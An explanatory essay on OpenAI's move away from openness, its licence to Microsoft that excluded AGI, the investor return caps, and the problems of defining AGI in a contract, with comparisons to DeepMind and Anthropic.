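# Licensing AI before AGI, and withholding it after: commercial licences, release thresholds and the case for open models

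## The ways to release an AI model, and why OpenAI moved away from openness

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders promised to spread AI widely. In 2019 it started to fund its research by licensing technology to Microsoft. The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as systems that outperform people at most paid work. The two companies later renegotiated that boundary and dropped it in April 2026. AI developers still hold some models back, now mostly because a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under either approach, someone decides who may use a powerful model and on what terms, and much depends on which parts of the model the developer releases.

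### What a model consists of

A large AI model is mostly a long list of numbers. Before training, those numbers are close to random. A training program feeds the model a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers call the resulting numbers the model weights.

To use the weights, a person also needs a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Anyone with both, and enough suitable chips, can run the model in private for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on examples they choose. This usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

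Training code is much less useful by itself. Without the weights, somebody must still train the model, which takes data and computing time and is enormously expensive for a leading model. Training methods are the know-how around the code: which data to use, which settings work and which experiments failed. Reading about them can help a rival laboratory avoid some expensive mistakes, but a hobbyist without the hardware can do very little with them.

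Developers build in some safeguards by training a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They also filter the model's inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Six ways to release one

The table is ordered roughly from least to most open. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

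| Way of releasing | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it update the safeguards? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access | Vetted people or organisations | Yes, if the developer runs the model | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| API access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
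| Licence to one partner | The partner, and often its customers | If the partner has a copy, only as the contract allows | If the partner has a copy, only with its cooperation | Through the contract, or in court |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware | No | Only in new versions | No |
| Full open source | Anyone, including people who want to rebuild it | No | Only in new versions | No |

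Some of the yes answers need qualifying. A business customer may negotiate an API contract under which the developer keeps no record of the customer's requests, which leaves little to monitor. A developer can withdraw a model but not the answers it has already given, and a competitor may have collected enough of those answers to train its own model.

The partner licence is hard to place in the order because it reaches fewer people than an API but may give them far more access to the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is an example. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, texted Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products, while OpenAI continued to offer everyone else API access. The message is an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk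 v. Altman* (2026) catalogues the exhibits.

The developer has no control over a model after either an open-weight release or a full open-source one. An open-weight release lets other people run and alter the model, but they have to guess at much of how it was made. Full open source adds the training code and data, so they can also check what went into the model or rebuild it with changes.

Only some of these choices are reversible. A developer that starts with an API can publish the weights later. Once it has published them, it can release a safer version, but it cannot remove the first version from the computers that downloaded it. This gives a cautious laboratory a reason to begin near the top of the table. OpenAI's founders planned instead to start open and become more closed later.

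### What OpenAI promised in 2015

Altman's first proposals to Musk already left room for secrecy. In June 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide how to do that when it wasn't obvious. They would also have an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Musk agreed to all of it.

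That autumn Altman twice proposed a formal check on releases. The Verge reports that in October he proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for anything dangerous. On November 20 he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published this email with Musk's reply, in which he addressed the corporate structure but not the release rule.

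The rule did not make it into the bylaws. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the bylaws as they took effect on January 4, 2016, and they contain nothing about consent to releases. They put the board in general charge of the corporation, so the directors could have stopped a release they knew about, but the bylaws didn't require anyone to ask them first. Something like the 2015 idea seems to exist today. Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, says in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board "supposedly" has the power to halt the release of a model.

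In public the founders talked mostly about sharing. The certificate of incorporation, dated December 8, 2015, committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the phrase "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Three days later the launch announcement promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. This promise covered methods and code. The founders said nothing about weights, which mattered little in 2015.

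The announcement also contained an often-quoted sentence that exists in two versions. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The current version of OpenAI's page (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely". It is unclear when or why the company cut the word. The original promise made an exception for safety, so the current text makes OpenAI look as though it promised more than it did.

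### Sutskever's case for closing up

The founders discussed that exception within a month. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger, and linked to a Slate Star Codex blog post that argued this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, read the post and summarised it for Musk in an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces from the trial record.

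The argument assumes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system reaches a certain level and then improves too fast for anyone to react. It also assumes that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. A laboratory that publishes everything would then help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, who could use the published work, skip the difficult safety part and build an unsafe system first. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

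OpenAI has relied heavily on this exchange, quoting it in a post answering Musk's first lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024) to show that he had never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. The email is good evidence for that narrow point, but the quotation in the post ends just before the remark about recruitment. That remark suggests that the early openness was partly a way to hire people, and that the founders expected it to end. Musk seems to have thought along similar lines. In December 2015, while drafting the launch announcement with Altman, he wrote that its whole point was to attract top talent. The only hint of all this in the published announcement was the word "safely".

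The founders also did not object to secrecy itself. In May 2016, when Google's policy staff worried that OpenAI might campaign against closed AI, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk he would reassure them. He wrote that it was fine to make money from proprietary AI and that OpenAI might have revenue one day.

A second argument against openness was more about competition than safety. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He said that continuing to publish might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Like Sutskever's argument, this one holds that published methods are most useful to whoever owns the most computers, but it does not depend on that owner being malicious.

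### The Charter

OpenAI published its position as policy in its Charter of April 2018. It said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is open to dispute, but the Microsoft agreements later relied on it. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

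OpenAI said in its Charter that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more work on safety, policy and standards instead. The Charter does not mention Karpathy's worry about helping a richer competitor. It is hard to tell from the documents how much that worry counted in the decision, but Musk had forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman less than three months before the Charter came out, with the comment that Karpathy was right.

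OpenAI also changed what it proposed to distribute. In the 2015 announcement, it was AI itself. In the form that reached the California regulator in August 2017, OpenAI wanted "AI's benefits" to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible, though it also said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way. The later Charter used the heading "Broadly distributed benefits". A company can distribute benefits through a paid product, a free chatbot or a cheque without publishing anything. The Charter still has some official standing because the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the restructured company to keep publishing it.

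### The need for money

Computing costs pushed in the same direction. At the launch, donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But most of the money never came. By OpenAI's own count in 2024, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The research also needed far more hardware than the founders had assumed.

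They learned this largely from training a system to play the video game Dota 2 in 2017, when OpenAI found that the same general learning method kept improving as it got more computing power. Sutskever told Musk that June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July Sutskever asked to increase the number of graphics processors, the chips used for training, from 600 to 5,000. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year, which donors could perhaps have covered. But he expected spending to grow exponentially every year, and estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost something under $10 billion, around seventy times what the nonprofit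 had ever raised in donations.

He was right about the growth. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) stated that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which had come out two years earlier. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that it had no choice but to seek investors, but Musk, its opponent in the case, made a similar point at the time. He had left the board in February 2018 after a fight over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, and that December he wrote that the laboratory needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

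In March 2019, OpenAI created a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) described it as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed a statement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money as a result.

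This structure did not forbid OpenAI from publishing its models, but it gave the company investors to repay, and a model that anyone can download for free is hard to sell. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would build technology and no commercial products for the time being, and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year, and in October Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, compared this with the $4.6 billion that the charity United Way says it takes in annually. OpenAI could not wait until it had built AGI to bring in money on that scale, so it soon had to find something to sell.

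## What the licence gave Microsoft and what it kept back

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead of building a product, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Building a product was the "most obvious way to cover costs", OpenAI (2019) explained, "but that would mean changing our focus". Karpathy had given Musk the same reason eighteen months earlier, warning in his email about competing with Google that building a product from scratch would take focus away from research. The Verge lists the email among the trial exhibits.

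OpenAI said at first that it would decide case by case what to license. Brockman told Fortune that week that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

OpenAI did not avoid products for long. In June 2020 it began selling programmers access to its models through an API. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, and within three months it was charging $20 a month for a better version. By 2025 the consumer business was big enough for OpenAI to hire a separate chief executive to run its applications. Microsoft sold the same models through its Azure cloud service and built them into its Copilot assistants, so OpenAI was competing with the partner it had chosen in order to avoid building products. It still needed the money, and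 ChatGPT increased that need because every answer uses computing power.

### What each side gave

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had also supplied custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site. OpenAI had agreed in 2019 to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, so some of the cash went back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

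In return, Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's models and sell products based on them. It also got what Nadella called "know-how", and the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. That number was due to grow until Microsoft had one embedded employee for every ten at OpenAI. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. Nadella maintained that none of this gave Microsoft operational control, the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported.

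Microsoft's licence was "exclusive", but OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Lawyers normally use "exclusive" for a licence that shuts out everyone else, including the owner. This arrangement was closer to what they call a sole licence, under which the owner can still compete with the only licensee.

Microsoft could also earn money from the relationship through OpenAI's payments for cloud services, a share of OpenAI's profits and a return on its investment. In recorded testimony, a Microsoft executive put the revenue so far at about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

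Nadella worried about how much Microsoft was giving up. In April 2022 he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. According to GeekWire, Nadella explained in court that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". This explains why he wanted the know-how as well as the finished models, since Microsoft would need it to carry on alone if the partnership ended.

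### The exclusion of AGI

The 2019 contract is 36 pages and became public as a trial exhibit in May 2026. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the one in OpenAI's Charter except that it has "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". The difference could matter if a collection of specialised programs together outperformed people at most work but no single program did.

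Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial, so nobody could say in advance when the licence would end. The contract in force after 2023 also had a fixed time limit. Microsoft said in a January 2025 blog post that it ran through 2030.

Accounts of the trial disagree about when Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology. Piedmont Exedra dates them to the 2025 restructuring. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyer described the 2023 terms as already including AGI. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that its licences with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and the newsletter TBPN Digest (2025) listed rights to post-AGI models among the things Microsoft gained in October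 2025.

### The GPT-3 licence

In September 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the first well-known use of the arrangement. OpenAI had been offering the model through its API for three months and said that API customers would notice no change.

Those customers could only send requests to GPT-3. Microsoft had its own copy, so it could alter the model and build it into other software. In May 2021 it announced a feature in Power Apps, its tool for building business software, that used GPT-3 to turn plain English into formulas.

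OpenAI could still sell API access to anyone, including Microsoft's competitors, but it could not give them a copy of the model. An exclusive licence is also hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, which amounts to licensing everybody. TBPN Digest counted the freedom to release open-weight models among OpenAI's gains in October 2025, which suggests that earlier terms had restricted such releases. That restriction cannot have been absolute, since OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August.

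Musk objected publicly in September 2020, writing that "this does seem like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman texted him the following month that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was still the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". In the same message, he described Microsoft's copy and the continuing API. Musk replied that being hypocritical, or appearing to be, was not a winning approach, and told Altman to "at least change the name".

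Altman had a good answer to the charge that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. OpenAI could still offer its work to the public without Microsoft's permission, and did so with ChatGPT. But he did not really answer the point about openness, since nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could study GPT-3's weights or build on them.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, anticipated this objection in a March 2018 email. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about Altman's commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a "closed, for profit thing". The judge cited the email when she let Musk's claim against Microsoft go to trial, according to Ithildin's digest of the court filings, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the headline of OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court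 battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether the licence betrayed the mission.

### The return cap

The exclusion of AGI limited what technology Microsoft could have. A separate term capped its returns. The contracts called each investor's cap a "target redemption amount".

OpenAI refused to disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns in 2019. The figure came out at the trial, in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment. A footnote added that from 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it.

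If the increase applied to the whole target, the arithmetic before inflation would be:

- after three years, $92 billion × 1.2³ = $159.0 billion
- after four years, $92 billion × 1.2⁴ = $190.8 billion

This matches the statement in court by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the target would more than double in less than four years. Ithildin's summary of the filings gives a lower figure because it applies the 20% increase only to the 2023 investment. The table follows that summary and assumes that OpenAI pays nothing in the meantime.

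| Investment | Original target | Multiple | After three increases | After four increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021: $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023: $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 | $103.7 billion | $124.4 billion |
| Total: $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 | $135.7 billion | $156.4 billion |

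The second version is probably the accurate one, since it breaks the target down by investment and the parts add up to exactly $92 billion. Even so, a cap that grows by a fifth each year is weak. After ten years without a payment, the target on the 2023 investment alone would be about $372 billion, or 37 times the amount invested.

The nonprofit ranked low in the order of payment. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of the total, while Microsoft's was about a third. The investment vehicle for OpenAI's employees had a target of $150 billion, which was most of the rest. The nonprofit would also receive everything above the $275 billion, but Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would reduce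 that remainder.

Nadella replied that the figure in the memo could as easily have been zero or negative. That was a fair point about 2019, when few people would have invested in a laboratory with almost no revenue. OpenAI's draft investor terms of August 2018 had included a warning to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". His point is harder to apply to the $10 billion Microsoft committed in 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out.

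OpenAI defended the cap by arguing that AGI would be worth many times more than any investor's limit, so most of the value would still reach humanity. On that reasoning, profits from AGI would first go to Microsoft, up to its cap, so Microsoft could be shut out of the technology and still collect tens of billions of dollars from it. The defence is also much stronger if AGI arrives early, before the cap has had time to grow. OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned the cap in the 2025 restructuring, which gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% with no limit on its returns.

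### Could OpenAI have kept AGI to itself?

The exclusion had a practical weakness. AGI would presumably grow out of earlier models, and Microsoft already had those.

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in January that falls just short of AGI and licenses it as usual, then finishes a successor in July that qualifies as AGI. Microsoft has no right to the July model, so the exclusion withholds six months of progress. But Microsoft still has the January weights, the code to run and fine-tune them, and most of the know-how behind them. It also has employees who were in OpenAI's offices while the July model was in training.

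The value of a six-month lead depends on how quickly AI improves after AGI. If the July model can do AI research itself, OpenAI might pull further ahead every week, and the January model would soon be of little use to anyone. Sutskever had this kind of hard takeoff in mind in 2016, and in that case the exclusion keeps back nearly everything that matters. If progress continues at its old pace, Microsoft could train the January model further and produce something similar within about a year, and the exclusion would protect relatively little.

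To cover the slow case, OpenAI needed to restrict what Microsoft did with the technology it already had. Press reports in 2025 said the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI. In November that year, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described a broader restriction. He said that until October the contract had stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own at all, and had limited the size of the models it could train, measured in computing operations.

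A bar on using OpenAI's technology for AGI is harder to enforce than a limit on computing operations, because somebody has to trace ideas. If a Microsoft engineer learns at OpenAI that a certain way of preparing data works well, and a Microsoft model later uses something similar, it is hard to prove where the idea came from. Intentions are no easier to prove, because a company trying to build AGI and one trying to build a better office assistant would do much the same things for years. A computing limit is easier to check because training runs leave records of their size, but it gets out of date as researchers learn to train better models with less computing.

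In October 2025 the companies narrowed the restriction. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, but computing thresholds would apply if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI. Applying them would again require tracing which of Microsoft's ideas came from OpenAI.

The same agreement treated "research" separately from model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Microsoft's rights to these methods would end at AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would last through 2032. By the time of this agreement, OpenAI seems to have cared more about protecting its methods than its finished models, though people who had learned the methods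 would still remember them after the rights expired.

Two other facts weakened the exclusion. The first was that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's hardware. In its 2019 announcement OpenAI promised a platform inside Microsoft's cloud "which will scale to AGI", so it expected to create AGI on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft would then have been storing a system that it had no right to use. Encryption and access controls can help prevent unauthorised use, but OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for electricity and chips.

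Microsoft could also have hired OpenAI's staff. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. Within a day Microsoft's lawyers were preparing the paperwork for a new company to employ them. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that customers need not worry about the crisis, because Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" if OpenAI disappeared. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire Altman, testified that the job offer "changed the calculus" for the board. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had the existing models, the computers and most of the people likely to build AGI, and OpenAI might never have built the technology that the licence excluded. Musk had told Altman of a similar concern that May, that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

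Microsoft's own record is some evidence that know-how is harder to transfer than the January-to-July example implies. Microsoft had years of access to OpenAI's models and methods but did not become a leading developer in its own right. MAI-1-preview, a large language model that it trained in-house and released in August 2025, entered a popular public ranking in 13th place. This evidence is weak, though, because Microsoft was still working under the size limit and had little reason to duplicate models it could already use. It has since begun to compete more seriously. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that Microsoft had given up the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models. Less than two months after that change, Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described Microsoft's effort to build frontier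 models of its own.

The exclusion could probably have kept Microsoft from using the AGI system itself, at least for a while, but it could have kept Microsoft far behind only if AGI made progress much faster or the limits on Microsoft's own research held. Those limits seem to have mattered more than the exclusion, though they attracted much less attention.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders sought a similar protection from a weaker position. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, the two sides signed an agreement around the time of the sale that would put any AGI under the control of an ethics board. The founders then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such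 powerful AI. It also reported that Google had ended the talks that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

The main difference was ownership. OpenAI wrote its exclusion of AGI into the contract before it took Microsoft's money, and Microsoft could not remove it without OpenAI's consent. DeepMind had already sold itself to Google, so Google owned its technology and the founders were asking for some of it back. They could threaten to resign but had little else to bargain with. Both laboratories, however, relied on a much richer company for computing power, and neither kept AGI from that company permanently, as OpenAI's exclusion lasted only about six years.

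Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google since 2023. None of the three has announced a term that would cut off an investor's access at AGI, though they have not published the full contracts. Anthropic has mostly protected itself by having more than one partner. Amazon and Google both hold minority stakes and sell access to Claude through their clouds, but neither has an exclusive licence. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust therefore affects who runs Anthropic and whether it releases a model, but it does not take back technology that a partner already has.

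Some of the leakage problem applies to Anthropic too. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models, Amazon copies a supplier's model into accounts that the supplier cannot enter. Amazon may have no right to study or retrain Claude, but that protection is again contractual. Anthropic can decide separately for each model whether to put it on the service, without anyone having to agree on what counts as AGI.

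## How the line between pre-AGI and AGI could be drawn

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's Charter. A mission statement's definition only has to convey the general idea, but a contract's definition determines when one company loses valuable rights, so both companies have to be able to agree on whether a system meets it. The two companies had opposite interests, since OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early and Microsoft if it came late.

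### What a contract needs from the line

The event that marks the line has to leave some trace other than an opinion, and an outsider has to be able to check it without taking either company's word. It should also be hard to game in either direction, because a developer that controls a model can train it to pass a test or hold it back so that it fails.

A test for AGI has to produce its result in time for the model to be withheld. If the test takes a year and the partner gets each model on release, the partner will have had AGI for a year by the time the result arrives. The line should also relate to why the parties wanted to withhold the technology. OpenAI worried that AGI might be dangerous and might give its owner enormous power, so a harmless product should not cross the line just because it is lucrative.

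The table gives rough ratings for six candidates.

| Candidate for the line | Observable | Checkable by an outsider | Hard to game | Timely | Relevant to the reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (the Charter) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit ("sufficient AGI") | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
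| Reaching a level on a graded scale | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Passing a battery of cognitive tests | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Completing tasks of a certain length | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Replacing AI researchers | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

The tests that outsiders can run most easily have the least to do with danger or power. An AI's ability to replace AI researchers is directly relevant to both, but most of the evidence for it is inside the laboratory.

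### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI has defined AGI in different ways. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* used "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". The two terms differ, since a factory robot is automated but not very autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work.

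The Charter's definition can be read in several ways. A system might outperform people by doing better work, or by doing equally good work for less money. The people might be average workers in each occupation or the best ones. And "most" could mean more than half of all tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

Imagine a town with 100 workers in five occupations. The workers in each occupation divide their time equally among its tasks. An AI system does some of those tasks better than they do, but cannot do any of the physical ones.

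| Occupation | Workers | Total yearly wages | Tasks | Physical tasks | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | $1.2 million | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Bookkeepers | 10 | $0.5 million | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Nurses | 25 | $2.0 million | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Builders | 50 | $3.0 million | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Managers | 5 | $0.9 million | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | $7.6 million | 80 | 20 | 45 |

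The AI's share of the town's work is then:

- by tasks, 45 ÷ 80 = 56%
- by wages, (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.3 + 3.0 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ÷ 7.6 = 2.67 ÷ 7.6 = 35%
- by wages with physical work left out, 2.67 ÷ 4.0 = 67%

So the system counts as AGI when measured by tasks, but when measured by wages it counts only if the parties exclude physical work. OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude physical work, though many researchers who measure AI do.

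The count of tasks is also easy to manipulate. If somebody splits each of the builders' ten tasks into four smaller ones, the AI does 48 tasks out of 110, or 44%, and is no longer AGI by that measure either.

Another problem with wages is that they change once a machine can do the work. Suppose the AI does its 45 tasks for a tenth of what people charged. Those tasks now cost $0.267 million a year instead of $2.67 million, while the rest of the non-physical work still costs $1.33 million. The AI's share of non-physical work drops from 67% to 17%, even though the AI is no less capable. A contract could avoid this by using prices from a fixed year. Some forecasters similarly set their threshold at more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

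That threshold depends on what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that this is hard to establish until the AI is deployed. This is a problem for a contract that withholds AGI from the main commercial partner, because fewer people will be using the system at work. Aguilera Briones scored several definitions on five criteria for how well they could settle public disputes, and rated the Charter's definition only "partial" on each. One researcher assigned these scores, with no second rater, but the invented town suggests that they are, if anything, generous.

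No court has had to interpret the definition either. The Information reported that the judge at Musk's trial told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

### $100 billion in profit

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added the "sufficient AGI" test in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

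The dollar threshold is not much easier to check than the Charter definition, because it refers to the "ability" to make profits. Auditors can verify past profits, but by the time OpenAI had made $100 billion, the system responsible would probably have been on sale for years, and Microsoft would have had it all along. A system could have the ability to make $100 billion much earlier, but establishing this requires a forecast of prices, costs and competition. The total also depends on whether future profits are discounted. A system that will earn $10 billion a year for ten years makes $100 billion in total, but at a discount rate of 10% those profits are worth only about $61 billion today.

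Profit is also a poor guide to capability. Microsoft earned about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, mostly from ordinary software and cloud computing. If three companies built AGI at about the same time and started a price war, they might all make little money from it. OpenAI and Microsoft could also influence the profit figure, since OpenAI chose how much to spend on research and Microsoft charged it for computing.

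The threshold may not have been fixed at $100 billion. If the contract defined it by the investors' return caps, it would have risen as the caps rose, making the contract's definition of AGI harder to meet every year for reasons unconnected with AI.

The test makes more sense as a guarantee of repayment. Microsoft was investing $10 billion and had an interest in keeping its licence until it got its money back. It hardly matters for that purpose whether the product that earns the money is intelligent.

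### Graded scales

A scale with several levels removes the need to define exactly where intelligence becomes "general". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which starts at Level 0, no AI. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A system at Level 5, the highest, outperforms everyone.

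Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. The next level up, Competent AGI, is closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. To reach it, a system has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical work doesn't count, but the threshold is again "most" tasks, so someone still has to decide which tasks to list.

One of Morris and colleagues' principles would be very useful in a contract. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they did not require a system to be deployed in the real world to qualify as AGI, since legal, ethical or safety concerns might prevent deployment. A laboratory could therefore reach the line with a model it had never released.

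The DeepMind scale is less useful for settling an actual dispute, because it came without a set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also by DeepMind researchers, notes the field's lack of empirical grounding and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the scale divides systems only into "narrow" and "general", and they proposed five levels of generality instead. Five levels describe systems better, but they give the parties to a contract more boundaries to argue about.

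Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-stage scale: chatbots, "reasoners", agents, "innovators" and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI researchers then wrote a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company never published and which became part of its dispute with Microsoft.

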